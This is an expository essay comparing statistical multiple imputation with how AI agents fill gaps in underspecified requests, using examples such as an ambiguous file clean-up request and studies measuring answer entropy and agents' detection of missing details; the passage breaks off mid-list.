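# How AI systems should fill gaps in underspecified requests without erasing uncertainty

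## Requests as incomplete data

An underspecified request leaves open something that the person or system carrying it out has to decide. Most requests between people are underspecified to some degree, and so are most requests to AI systems built on language models, which generate text and can also act on files, calendars and accounts through other software. Statisticians have long worked on a related problem, data sets with missing values, and have a developed theory of what happens when someone fills those values in.

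Suppose an office worker types "Clean up the old report files" to an AI agent with access to a shared folder that contains dozens of drafts alongside the finished reports. The worker may want the agent to delete the drafts, or to archive them by moving them somewhere people can still find them. Each of these is a reading, one complete version of what the worker may have meant.

The worker's request to "clean up" the drafts could mean deleting or archiving them, but the agent can't act on the files without choosing a specific meaning. Even a compromise, such as archiving the drafts now and deleting them after a month, is a reading the worker never stated. The agent may make this choice without noticing that the request was ambiguous. Asking the worker leaves the ambiguity unresolved a little longer.

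### Ambiguity, missingness and vagueness

The request is incomplete in at least three ways. "Clean up" is ambiguous because it has several distinct readings. If the worker meant archiving, the request is also missing a destination. "Old" has a clear meaning but is vague, because nothing sets the age at which a report file becomes old.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the words "harmful" and "tall" to distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. "Harmful" is ambiguous because harm can be physical, emotional or reputational, and a reader has to choose among these meanings. "Tall" is vague because it has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply. A word can be both ambiguous and vague, since a reader who has settled on emotional harm still faces borderline cases.

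They are mainly concerned with contested terms such as "hate speech", which have several legitimate meanings and no single correct one to recover. They accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful. The office worker's request is easier in one respect, because the worker probably had something in mind. The comparison with missing data is natural here because the agent lacks a value that exists but that it cannot see, such as a choice between two actions, a folder name, or a cutoff date.

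### A table with holes

In statistics, missing data usually appears as empty cells in a table with one row per person or day and one column per measurement. The glossary by Rässler, Rubin and Schenker, in *Incomplete Data*, distinguishes unit nonresponse, where someone returns nothing, from item nonresponse, where they answer some questions and skip others. An underspecified request resembles item nonresponse.

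Even a simple mean can't be computed when a value is missing. The mean of 1, 2 and 4 is 2.33, but if the 4 is missing, leaving out the blank gives 1.5. The statistician Stef van Buuren gives a larger example in his textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* (2018). An analyst has a table of air measurements covering 153 days and wants to predict ozone levels from wind speed. Ozone readings are missing for 37 days, so the software drops those rows and fits its model to the other 116. Adding solar radiation to the model raises the number of dropped days to 42, so changing the question also changes the data used to answer it. Several widely used statistics packages drop incomplete rows by default, without reporting an error.

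Dropping incomplete rows wastes data, and it can give misleading results when those rows differ from the complete ones. An assistant that similarly declined every incomplete request would have few left to answer.

The alternative is imputation, which means replacing a missing value with a substitute or, by extension, supplying what a request leaves out. Single imputation fills each gap once and then treats the substitute as if it were an observed value. The textbook describes several ways to choose the substitute. If a woman's height is missing from a survey, the analyst can use the mean height of everyone in the table or predict her height from other columns, such as age. Categories have no mean, so the quick fix for them is the mode, the most frequent value.

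A draw works differently. It is a value picked at random in proportion to its probability. For a missing height, the analyst starts from the prediction and adds a random amount, scaled to how widely real heights scatter around such predictions. Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values*, writes the two methods as

- predict: ẏ = ŷ
- draw: ẏ = ŷ + ε

where ẏ is the fill, ŷ the predicted value and ε the random amount. With categories the contrast is starker. Suppose 70 of every 100 comparable households own their home and 30 rent. Filling by the mode writes "owns" in every blank, while filling by a draw writes "owns" with probability 0.7 and "rents" with probability 0.3.

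Each of these methods, including the single draw, makes results look more certain than they are, because later calculations treat filled-in values as if they had been observed. Multiple imputation is the standard remedy. According to van Buuren's textbook, it arose from a problem with missing incomes in the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey. In 1977 Fritz Scheuren, who was working on a joint project of the Social Security Administration and the Census Bureau, saw that the existing method of filling in incomes gave no proper way to calculate the uncertainty of the results. He asked the statistician Donald Rubin what to do instead, and Rubin proposed making several completed versions of the data.

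The method has three steps:

1. Fill. The analyst fills every gap m times with different draws, which gives m complete tables. They agree wherever there was an observation and differ only in the fills.
2. Analyse. The analyst runs the same calculation on each table, exactly as if it had been complete from the start. The results differ, and they differ only because nobody knows the missing values.
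3. Combine. The analyst averages the m results and works out how uncertain that average is.

How much the fills vary depends on how well the rest of the table predicts the missing value. If a respondent to a disability survey reported being able to walk but skipped the question about getting up from a chair, the missing answer is about 99% likely to be "yes", and nearly every completed table will contain it. If the analyst knows only that a missing height belongs to a woman, the fills will vary a good deal from table to table.

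For the last step, Rubin gave a formula for the total variance, variance being the standard measure of how far an estimate may stray:

T = Ū + (1 + 1/m) × B

Ū is the average variance within each completed table, which measures the ordinary uncertainty from studying a sample. B is the variance between the m results, which measures the extra uncertainty from the gaps. The term B/m corrects for having made only m versions. In one of the textbook's examples, ten completed versions of a health data set give an average slope of −2.13 for body mass index against age, with Ū = 0.906 and B = 0.238. The total variance is 0.906 + 1.1 × 0.238, or about 1.17, and roughly 22% of it is due to the missing values. An analyst who filled the table only once could not calculate B, so their total would leave out the uncertainty from the gaps.

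### Why a value is missing

How much we can trust a filled-in value depends on why the original is missing. In 1976 Rubin sorted the possible reasons into three mechanisms. *Rebutting Existing Misconceptions About Multiple Imputation* (van Ginkel, Linting and colleagues, 2019) illustrates them with surveys.

Values are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap is unrelated to anything, observed or not, as when a respondent skips a question by accident. The remaining answers still represent everyone, and the only loss is a smaller sample.

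Statisticians use the misleading name "missing at random" for values whose chance of being missing depends only on data the analyst can see. Suppose women skip the income question more often than men, and the survey records everyone's gender. Dropping the incomplete forms would leave too few women, but the analyst can use the recorded gender to correct for this.

Values are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. If people with high incomes skip the income question because their incomes are high, the average recorded income will be too low, and the rest of the table may not reveal this. Statistical tests can give evidence that values are not missing completely at random. However, van Ginkel and colleagues point out that these tests cannot distinguish values missing at random from values missing not at random without outside information about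 the population.

Omissions from requests are probably often of this last kind. People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them. If everyone in the office archives old drafts, a worker who wants them archived may see no need to say so, whereas one who wants them deleted might say it explicitly. Leaving the detail out would then be evidence for archiving. It could instead be evidence for deletion, if people who take "clean up" to mean deletion never consider that it might mean anything else. Either way, a record of fully specified requests would be a poor guide to what people mean when they omit the detail.

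### From completed tables to sampled answers

*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (Van Buuren, 2026) applies this framework to language models. A model usually generates text partly at random, so asking it the same question ten times can produce different answers. Van Buuren proposes treating each answer as the result from one completed version of the data. The missing data is the context the model does not see, and the spread between answers represents the uncertainty caused by the missing context. He infers that a model's answers should vary more when it has less context. He tested this on factual questions by removing parts of the passages that contained the answers.

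The first two columns of the table below follow his correspondence. The last column goes a step further by extending it to the office worker's request, where the missing part is an intention rather than a passage of text.

| Multiple imputation | Repeated sampling, after van Buuren | The report-files request |
|---|---|---|
| Observed values | Context the model sees | The worker's words and the contents of the folder |
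| Missing values | Context the model does not see | What the worker meant by "clean up" |
| Distribution from which the analyst draws fills | A distribution implicit in the model | How probable the model makes deleting and archiving |
| Result from one completed table | One sampled answer | One proposed action |
| Average of the results | Share of samples that give each answer | Share of proposals that delete and share that archive |
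| Variance between results, B | Response entropy | How evenly the proposals divide |

Response entropy takes the place of B because words have no variance. It measures how widely repeated answers to the same input are spread over different answers:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of samples that give answer k. If an agent proposes archiving in ten runs out of ten, H is 0. With seven proposals to archive and three to delete it is about 0.61 (using natural logarithms), and with five of each it reaches 0.69, the highest value possible for two answers.

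### Where the comparison is imperfect

The textbook defines the target of multiple imputation as a quantity that one could calculate from the whole population, such as mean income. No single filled-in value has to be right, provided that the values as a group have the right spread. The agent, however, has to match one office worker's intention, and it cannot carry out an average of deleting and archiving.

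Random draws from the plausible meanings of a request show how uncertain an agent should be, but they are a poor way to choose one action for one person, even before considering the harm each mistake would do. Suppose that 70% of workers who type this request want the drafts archived and 30% want them deleted. An agent that always archives is right for 70% of them, while one that picks at random with those same probabilities is right for 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The statistical view fits better for a company that sets a default for thousands of users, because it does face a population. An individual worker may not even have a settled intention to recover. Someone who has never thought about whether to delete or archive the drafts would form a preference only when asked.

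The other large difference is that an agent can usually ask. Statisticians also prefer a real answer to an imputed one, and Columbia Public Health's *Missing Data and Multiple Imputation* lists re-contacting participants among the ways to obtain complete data. But an analyst often receives the data long after the survey has closed, while the worker who typed the request is usually still there and can often settle the matter in one reply. An agent therefore has to choose between imputing and asking at every gap, and methods built for respondents who are out of reach are little help in making that choice.

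The comparison is also imperfect because a language model fills the gap and answers in one step. Multiple imputation produces completed tables that the analyst can inspect. In van Buuren's textbook, for example, a plot of ozone levels filled in with random draws shows one negative value, which is impossible for a concentration. Van Buuren notes that a language model produces its answer without first producing an explicit version of the missing context. The worker sees a tidy folder and perhaps a short confirmation. If the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, that text may include the interpretation it chose, but this isn't guaranteed.

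Running the same request several times can reveal some of the gaps that a single response hides. If the model archives the drafts in six of ten runs and deletes them in the other four, the request didn't settle which to do. If all ten runs match, the request may have been clear, or the model may have made the same unstated assumption each time.

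## What statisticians learned about filling in the most likely value

Filling every gap with the best guess keeps the typical error on each value as small as possible. It also distorts much of what people calculate from the filled data, especially where there is the least information to guess from. Van Buuren measured both effects in *Predicting missing values* by comparing predicted values with random draws.

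### A simulation with half the outcomes missing

He generated an artificial population of a million cases, each with two predictors and one outcome, so he knew every true answer. In the low-signal version, the predictors account for about a quarter of the variation in the outcome. He took a sample of 1,000 cases, deleted half the outcomes completely at random, filled them in by each method, and then ran ordinary analyses as if nothing had been missing. The table gives averages over 200 such samples. The cut-off is the value that 10% of cases truly exceed.

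| Low-signal data | Truth | Filled by prediction | Filled by a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of the outcome | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Cases above the cut-off | 10% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the first predictor | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Variation the predictors explain | 26% | 41% | 26% |

Prediction has half the squared error of drawing. But an analyst who used prediction would find about half as many cases above the cut-off as there really are, and would overestimate how closely the outcome is tied to the first predictor. If the outcome were blood pressure and the cut-off were the level for treatment, a clinic would plan to treat 54 patients per thousand when 100 need treatment.

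With predicted fills, the mean stays right, and so does the slope for estimating the outcome from the first predictor (0.40 in all three columns). But the slope for estimating that predictor from the outcome rises from 0.33 to 0.57. An analyst could therefore check the predicted fills on one question, find nothing wrong, and be badly misled on another.

The harm is smaller when the predictions are good. In a high-signal population, where the predictors explain 85% of the variation, predicted fills put 9.1% of cases above the cut-off and raise the correlation only from 0.87 to 0.90. The popular program missForest, which fills gaps with machine-learning predictions, has the same weakness. On its default settings, it put 5.7% of the low-signal cases above the cut-off, while mice, which uses draws, put 10.0% there.

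### Why predicted fills distort the results

A real outcome has a part that follows from the predictors and a part that doesn't, which statisticians call noise. In the low-signal population, the predictable part has a variance of 0.28 and the noise has a variance of 0.80, so real outcomes have a variance of 1.08. A predicted fill contains only the predictable part, so its variance is 0.28. Half the column is real and half is filled, so the variance averages to 0.68, and its square root is the standard deviation of 0.82 in the table.

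Filling in predictions leaves too few cases above the cut-off because most extreme outcomes are extreme due to noise, and the predictions have none. About 10% of the observed half exceed the cut-off, so a total of 5.4% means that only about 0.8% of the filled-in half do.

The correlation rises for a related reason. A correlation is the covariance of two variables, a measure of how they vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Prediction leaves the covariance at about 0.5 but shrinks the outcome's standard deviation. The divisor therefore falls from 1.04 to 0.82, and the correlation rises from 0.48 to 0.61, close to what van Buuren found. The relationship looks stronger than it is because the filled-in values match the predictions exactly.

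Drawing doubles the squared error because it adds a second source of noise. A prediction misses the true value by that value's own noise. A draw misses by that noise combined with the random amount the analyst added. The two are independent and have the same variance, so the total variance is twice the original. The added noise doesn't help guess any one value, but it gives the column as a whole the right spread.

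Predicted fills also make margins of error too narrow, which makes distorted estimates more damaging. The textbook chapter *How to evaluate imputation methods* tests this with 1,000 small data sets of 50 cases each, in which the true slope is 1 and half the predictor's values are missing. With predicted fills, the average slope was 1.34, and intervals meant to contain the true slope 95% of the time did so only 36% of the time. With draws, the average slope was 0.995, and the intervals contained the true slope 92.5% of the time. In the companion chapter *Imputation is not prediction*, which uses the same kind of data, predicted fills were nevertheless closer to the deleted values, with a typical error of 0.73 compared with 1.03 for draws.

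A larger sample doesn't help. Grzesiak, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *Do we Need Dozens of Methods for Real World Missing Value Imputation?*, give an example with 5,000 cases in which filling the gaps with predicted values gives an estimated slope of about 1.5, when the true slope is 1. Dropping the incomplete rows gives 1.03. This is safe here only because the gaps are completely random, but the example shows that filling gaps carelessly can distort a result more than leaving out the incomplete rows.

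### What each measure of error favours

Researchers often choose between methods by hiding some known values, filling them in, and seeing which method comes closest. The choice depends on how they measure closeness. As Näf, Spohn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Imputation Scores*, filling in the mean gives the lowest squared error, the median gives the lowest absolute error, and the mode gives the highest share of exact matches.

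To see the difference, suppose five office workers each ask an agent to clean up the old report files. By "old" they mean older than 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 years, respectively, and the agent can't tell the workers apart.

| Cut-off the agent uses | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (mean) | 6.8 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 2 years (median) | 7.8 | 1.8 | 20% |
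| 1 year (mode) | 10.8 | 2.0 | 40% |
| A random draw from the five | 13.6 | 2.6 | 28% |

Each fixed cut-off scores best on one measure, while the draw doesn't score best on any. But of the four methods, only repeated draws would show that one worker in five meant eight years. A benchmark that counts how often an AI agent guesses the intended reading is a hit rate, so it has the same bias towards the mode.

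Näf and colleagues also give a case where the method with the best score is plainly the worst. They took 1,000 points that form a spiral, deleted 30% of the coordinates, and filled them in three ways. Filling with local averages had the lowest squared error, but on a plot it looked much worse than filling with values picked at random from the same column. The average of several arms of a spiral tends to fall in the empty space between them, so the filled-in value is never very far from the truth but is often somewhere no real point could be.

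When data are categorical, the average may not be one of the categories. *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation* (Näf, 2026) reports that only 21 of the 73 methods in a benchmark by Grzesiak and colleagues could fill in categorical values without inventing new categories, such as 2.5 when the only codes are 2 and 3.

### Combining several fills

An analyst who fills the table only once will be overconfident, even if the filled values are random draws. Rubin's rule for combining m fills, T = Ū + (1 + 1/m) × B, corrects this, and an example shows by how much.

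Suppose an analyst fills in a table's missing values five times, and the completed tables give estimates of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, each with a variance of 1.

1. The combined estimate is the average, 6.
2. The average variance within the tables, Ū, is 1.
3. The estimates differ from 6 by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The squares of these add up to 10, and dividing by one less than the number of fills gives B = 10/4 = 2.5.
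4. The total variance is T = 1 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 4.
5. The part that comes from the gap is 1.2 × 2.5 = 3, or 75% of the total.

An analyst who filled in the table only once would have reported a variance of 1. If that fill gave an estimate of 4, the usual 95% interval would run from about 2 to 6. If it gave 8, the interval would run from about 6 to 10. Two careful analysts could therefore publish intervals that barely overlap, with no sign of a problem in either. Combining all five fills gives an interval from about 1.3 to 10.7, after a correction for having only five.

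Fifty fills would reduce T only from 4 to 3.55, and no number of fills could reduce it below 3.5, because extra fills shrink only the B/m term. Similarly, sampling a thousand answers to an ambiguous request from a language model measures the model's uncertainty more precisely than sampling ten, but it adds no information about what the person meant.

According to van Buuren's textbook, once missing data account for more than half of the variance, the result depends more on how the analyst made the fills than on the analysis. At 75%, a reader should ask about the fills first. The textbook's list *Some dangers, some do's and some don'ts* also warns against averaging the completed tables into one before analysing them. Averaging would cancel out most of the random amounts, leave values close to the predictions, and hide B.

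Rubin's rule is only as good as the fills. He called a method of filling "proper" if it meets three conditions, which hold on average over the different sets of gaps that could have occurred:

- The combined estimate matches the one the complete data would have given.
- The average variance within the tables matches the variance the complete data would have given.
- The variance between the tables is large enough to cover the real uncertainty from the gaps.

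An analyst can easily miss the third condition by estimating a prediction formula from a small sample and then drawing values around it as if it were exact, which leaves out the uncertainty in the formula. Näf warns that many flexible modern methods do this and that Rubin's rule then understates the variance. He suggests resampling the data and repeating the whole process, including the fills, though he notes that there is little theory behind this yet. An AI agent has a similar fault if its model gives one reading of a request a 95% probability when the right figure is 60%, because its samples will then agree more often than they should.

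Filled-in values can also fail when the person who fills them in and the person who uses them make different assumptions. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng called such conflicting assumptions uncongenial. Suppose one analyst fills in missing incomes from age alone, and a second uses the table to study income and health. The filled-in incomes have no connection with health beyond what age accounts for, so the second analyst will find a weaker link than the real one. According to *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference* (2026), a guide for analysts who study the effect of an exposure such as smoking, anyone filling in missing exposures has to use the outcome. More generally, whoever fills a gap needs to know what the value will be used for.

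### When a fixed fill is good enough

All of this applies to estimating something about a population, such as a mean, a slope or a share. When the goal is to predict an outcome for each new case, a crude fixed fill can be as good as any other.

*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) gives a small example of how a fixed fill can fail. A value X is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the outcome is X² plus noise, and X is missing half the time at random. A predictor that has learned from complete data squares whatever it receives. If the analyst fills a gap with the mean, 1/2, the prediction is 1/4, but the best prediction is the average of X², which is 1/3. With this kind of predictor, the analyst should instead use multiple imputation, feeding in many draws of X and averaging the squares to get 1/3.

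Now suppose the analyst also fills the gaps in the training data with 1/2 and trains a new predictor. An observed X is almost never exactly 1/2, so X was missing in practically every training case with that value. This makes 1/2 work as a code for "missing", even though it is a poor estimate of X. The average outcome of those cases is 1/3, so a flexible enough predictor will learn to give 1/3 when the value is exactly 1/2 and about 1/4 when it is very close to 1/2.

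Josse and colleagues proved that this works when only one variable has gaps and those gaps depend only on data the analyst can see. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, extended the proof to gaps in any number of numerical variables, for any reason, and for almost any fixed rule for filling them. The conditions that remain are strict:

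- Someone has trained the predictor on data filled by the same rule that applies when it is in use.
- The predictor can learn a relationship of any shape, and it has unlimited training data.
- The predictor can tell which values are fills.

Bertsimas, Delarue and Pauphilet (2021), in *Beyond Impute-Then-Regress*, showed that the last condition is essential and that filling categories with the mode breaks it. If the analyst writes "owns" for every household that didn't say whether it owns or rents, the predictor can't separate those households from the ones that reported owning, and its prediction blends the two groups. Making "missing" its own category fixes this. In tests on 41 data sets, filling with the mode clearly reduced accuracy when the researchers had simulated the outcomes, but they found no significant difference with real outcomes, so the loss of accuracy in practice may often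 be small.

A sudden jump at one value is hard to learn from limited data. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, tested how much the accuracy of the fills affects predictions. They randomly deleted 20% or 50% of the values in 19 data sets, then combined four ways of filling the gaps with three kinds of predictor. A gain of 0.1 in the accuracy of the fills, on a scale where 1 is perfect, typically improved the predictions by 0.01 or less. Adding a column that marked which values were fills generally helped, even though the gaps were random and the marks held no information about the outcome. They suspect that the marks let the predictor treat fills differently from observed values. They did not test random draws or multiple imputation, so their results are little evidence of whether those methods would have done better.

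The two bodies of work disagree less than they seem to. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) explains that they estimate different things. One is the probability of an outcome given the observed values, and the other also takes into account which values are missing. In the paper's example, a patient arrives at an emergency department after an injury, and doctors want to know whether the patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a serious brain injury may be unable to answer, so a missing answer makes brain injury more likely. Multiple imputation aims to estimate the first probability and can go wrong when the fact that a value is missing is itself informative. A predictor that uses this fact can estimate the second.

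This is an argument for AI agents to keep gaps visible. A language model that reads "clean up the old report files" can detect that the worker gave no cut-off date. But if it then calls a deletion tool that requires one, the tool receives a date with no sign of whether the worker or the model chose it. The tool is then like the predictor that squares whatever it receives. The training condition is also hard to meet, because it takes many incomplete requests, each paired with what the person turned out to want.

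### What carries over to requests

Even a predictor with the lowest possible average error can serve a large minority badly. Suppose 100 people send an agent the same request. Sixty mean A and 40 mean B, nothing in their messages tells them apart, and both mistakes are equally bad. As with the 70/30 split between archiving and deleting, random draws do worse than a fixed choice. Always choosing A serves the 60 people who mean A, while drawing at random for each person, with a 60% chance of A, serves 52 on average, 36 who mean A and 16 who mean B.

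Eight fewer people get the right answer with draws than with the most likely value. The agent's log has about 60 A's and 40 B's, which matches what people wanted overall, but 24 of the 40 people who got B wanted A. This is a bad trade for the person making the request. Statisticians accept it because they never give anyone a single draw as an answer.

An agent can avoid this trade-off by recording its uncertainty separately from its choice. If it has to act at once, it can choose A and note that B had a 40% chance. The note doesn't hurt the 60 people who wanted A, and it helps the other 40, or whoever handles the task next, find out what went wrong. The useful lesson from multiple imputation is therefore to identify the alternatives and carry them forward, which answering at random would not do.

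The record adds little when one person asks for one thing, looks at the result and corrects it, but it matters more when the choices accumulate.

The simplest case is many users making the same request. A default that always picks A fails the 40% who want B every time. The company's log would also contain only A's, so a manager who used it to decide whether anyone needs B would conclude that nobody does. A mode-seeking model, which gives the most likely reading more often than its probability warrants, would bias the log in the same direction even if nobody had set a default.

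Reusing filled-in data causes trouble because the person who fills a gap often can't foresee every use. The textbook distinguishes narrow-scope fills, which serve one analysis, from broad-scope fills, which have to serve many analyses by different people, and it makes whoever creates the fills responsible for stating their scope. Suppose a manager wants to know suppliers' average delivery time, so an agent compiles a table and fills in missing times with its best estimates. The average may be fine, but a month later a colleague uses the table to count the suppliers that take more than 30 days, and runs into the same problem as the analyst in van Buuren's simulation, who found half the cases above the cut-off. If the agent had marked the estimates and kept a range for each, the colleague could have corrected for this.

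A series of choices can lead to the wrong result even when each choice is the most likely one. Imagine 100 workers who ask an agent to clean up old report files. Forty want it to archive everything old, 40 want it to delete only the drafts, and 20 want it to archive only the drafts. In total, 60 want archiving and 60 want the agent to touch only drafts. If the agent chooses the action first and then the scope, following the majority each time, it will archive only the drafts, which just 20 workers wanted. Either of the other two readings would have satisfied 40. The agent would have avoided this by comparing complete readings, or by treating its first choice as a guess when it made the second.

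## Noticing a gap and testing whether it matters

An agent can't compare the readings of a request until it notices that there is more than one. Noticing this is harder when a detail is missing than when a word is ambiguous, because nothing in the request marks where the detail should have been. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the competing readings of an ambiguous request are present in its words.

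*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a helpful checklist, based on a study of what information agents lacked when they failed at 33 office tasks. Its four headings apply to "Clean up the old report files" as follows.

| Heading | What the agent needs to know | What the worker left open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, and what counts as finished | Whether to delete or archive |
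| Constraint | Limits, thresholds and methods | How old is "old" |
| Input | Which files, data or tools to use | Whether finished reports count, or only drafts |
| Context | Background knowledge and local rules | Whether the office has to keep drafts for a set time |

A checklist finds too much, because almost every request leaves many things open and most of them make no difference. The agent also needs a way to discard the ones that don't matter:

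1. Go through the four headings and write down each open point.
2. Complete the request in two or more plausible ways that differ only in that point.
3. Work out what would happen under each version.
4. Drop the point if the results are the same, and keep it if they differ.

The cut-off for "old" might be one year or two. If the folder has no files between one and two years old, both cut-offs pick out the same files and the gap doesn't matter, but it does if there are forty. The agent can find out by listing the folder, which changes nothing and doesn't interrupt the worker.

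When checking whether different readings of a request lead to the same answer, a system also has to consider what the person is likely to do next. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the tallest building in the world. The answer may be the same whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but a follow-up question could depend on which one the person meant.

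### Answers with less and less context

The easiest way to compare results is to run the same request several times. This works only if the answers vary more when information is missing. Van Buuren tested whether they do.

He took 400 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set in which the answer to each question is a short phrase from a passage, and used one question per passage. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini answered each question ten times at each of five levels of context: the whole passage, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of its characters, and no passage at all. Besides response entropy, H, he used two other measures:

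- Top-answer frequency is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Van Buuren calls this confidence.
- The resolution ratio is the share of the no-passage entropy, H₀, that the context removes: (H₀ − H)/H₀. It counts as 0 if the context doesn't reduce the entropy.

One question was about the theme of Super Bowl 50. Van Buuren shows five answers that the model gave without the passage. Two were identical and the other three were all different, so the top-answer frequency was 2/5, or 0.4, and the entropy was −0.4 ln 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 ln 0.2, or 1.33. With the whole passage, every answer was "Golden anniversary", so the entropy was 0 and the resolution ratio was 1. If half the passage had produced four matching answers and one different answer, the entropy would have been 0.50 and the ratio 0.62.

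Top-answer frequency ignores how the remaining answers are spread. If five of ten samples give the same answer, the top-answer frequency is 0.5 whatever the other five are. The entropy is 0.69 if those five all give a single rival answer, and 1.50 if they all differ.

Across all 400 questions, the full passage removed about 80% of the entropy, while top-answer frequency changed much less. Van Buuren separately examined 148 "context-sensitive" questions, where the passage made a large difference to the answers. Without the passage, accuracy on these fell to 0.05 while top-answer frequency stayed at 0.52, so reading that frequency as the chance of a correct answer would overestimate it about tenfold.

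Entropy also predicted accuracy slightly better than top-answer frequency did. With half the passage, entropy explained 24.3% of the variation in accuracy across all the questions, compared with 18.6% for top-answer frequency, the largest gap in the experiment. Even among the context-sensitive questions, entropy never explained more than 35.5%.

The context-sensitive results overstate how well entropy works, because van Buuren chose those questions partly for having high entropy without the passage and almost none with it. He also removed context only by cutting off the end of the passage, and gpt-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. The experiment supports using entropy rather than top-answer frequency, but not relying on entropy alone.

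### When every answer agrees

For 41 of the 400 questions, the model was always right with the passage and repeated a single wrong answer without it. Van Buuren calls these cases "biased". For example, when the model was asked what AFC stands for without the passage about American football, it kept answering "Asian Football Confederation". The entropy was zero in these cases, as it was for the 54 questions where the model repeated the right answer from memory. The model was therefore wrong on 43% of the 95 questions with zero entropy, and more samples of the same kind would not have revealed which ones.

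Richter and Papadakis (*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, 2026) found the same problem in larger models that write code. They made ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of 378 short programming tasks, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B write ten programs for each. Depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks. They behaved identically and were wrong on 23% to 55% of the tasks, compared with 10% to 11% for the original descriptions.

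Some of the original descriptions had gaps too. In one, the task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the developer's tests required the largest integer.

Taking more samples helps a little. On the original tasks, going from 10 samples to 25 reduced GPT-4.1-mini's rate of unanimous wrong answers from 11.1% to 8.5%. If a model produces a particular reading 1% of the time, an agent needs about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the model almost never produces that reading, no practical number of samples is enough.

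An agent could instead ask the model outright whether anything is missing, but recent evidence on this is discouraging. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had models check whether a statement in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, meant the same as a sentence from a textbook. The answer often depends on earlier text in the book. In one example, a sentence refers to a vector space without specifying which numbers it uses, and an earlier passage allows either real or complex numbers. A translation that covers only the complex numbers is therefore wrong, but this isn't clear from the sentence alone.

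Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text from 146 such pairs, which left 85 that nobody could settle from what remained. The models could mark parts of a translation as undecidable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight models at this, identified only 28.2% of the 85 as undecidable. It could do the mathematics when the researchers supplied context, judging 96.9% of the cases correctly when the context made the translation right and all of them when the context made it wrong. For 52 of the 85, it judged both versions correctly but gave a definite verdict on all three attempts without the context, failing to detect that a reading was missing even though it could judge each one when stated.

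Older and much smaller models had a similar weakness. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) found that the best model could tell an underspecified sentence from a fuller version 74% of the time when the prompt raised the issue. The models showed little uncertainty when the prompt only required an interpretation.

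A gap also becomes harder to notice once something has filled it. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model was asked for a total in dollars but given no prices, and it correctly replied that the total couldn't be determined. When the question included an invented price of $3, the model calculated a total of $42 without comment. In the same way, an agent that guesses early in a task could later miss the gap its guess filled.

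### Building the alternatives on purpose

A model may not produce a second reading by chance, so it is safer to construct one. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) does this for programming requests. A model names the open points in the request. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only in that point, then runs both to confirm that they give different results on some input. A person looks at the two results and picks one.

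For example, "return the n-th term" doesn't say whether counting starts at zero or one. If the sequence is 2, 4, 6, 8 and n is 3, counting from zero gives 8 and counting from one gives 6. The person can choose between these results without reading any code.

Mitsui tested the method on 40 tasks, each with one detail deliberately left unspecified and two reference programs that differed only in how they filled it in. With each of two models, the method found an input on which the reference programs behaved differently in 92.5% of the tasks. Unlike resampling, the method can work even when the model would make the same first choice every time, but the model still has to identify the unspecified detail.

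Ordinary software tests are a poor substitute. Three models wrote 600 sets of tests for the same tasks, and in 42.7% of these sets, a program following either reading could pass every test.

When a model looked for problems in the finished program and its tests, it named the planted point in only 4 of 30 reviews. It found the point in all 30 reviews of the request itself, but it typically listed seven points per review, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the planted one. Some of the others may have mattered too, but a person who received all seven would have had to work out which were worth answering. Comparing results can save them that work.

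The method suits small programs because running them twice takes little compute and does no harm. For the report files, an agent could list what it would delete or move under each reading without changing any files. Many tasks are too long or complicated for such a preview, and the only way to find out how a missing detail affects the outcome is to let agents attempt the task without it.

### Which gaps break a long task

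Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, did this with tasks that can take dozens or hundreds of steps. They took tasks from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents use tools from various software services; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair code. They kept tasks that agents could finish, or at least make substantial progress on, when given complete instructions.

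A language model then picked out the details in each set of instructions and rated how much harm a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one. For the final benchmark, it deleted one or two details per task. In one payroll task, the original instructions were to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of pay rates. The shortened version included the names of the same files and the columns of the finished spreadsheet, but not what to calculate.

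Agents attempted each shortened task several times, and the researchers sorted the gaps by what happened:

- Outcome-critical: every run failed.
- Divergent: at least one run succeeded, but the runs ended in different states.
- Benign: every run reached the same successful result, so the agents could evidently infer the detail.

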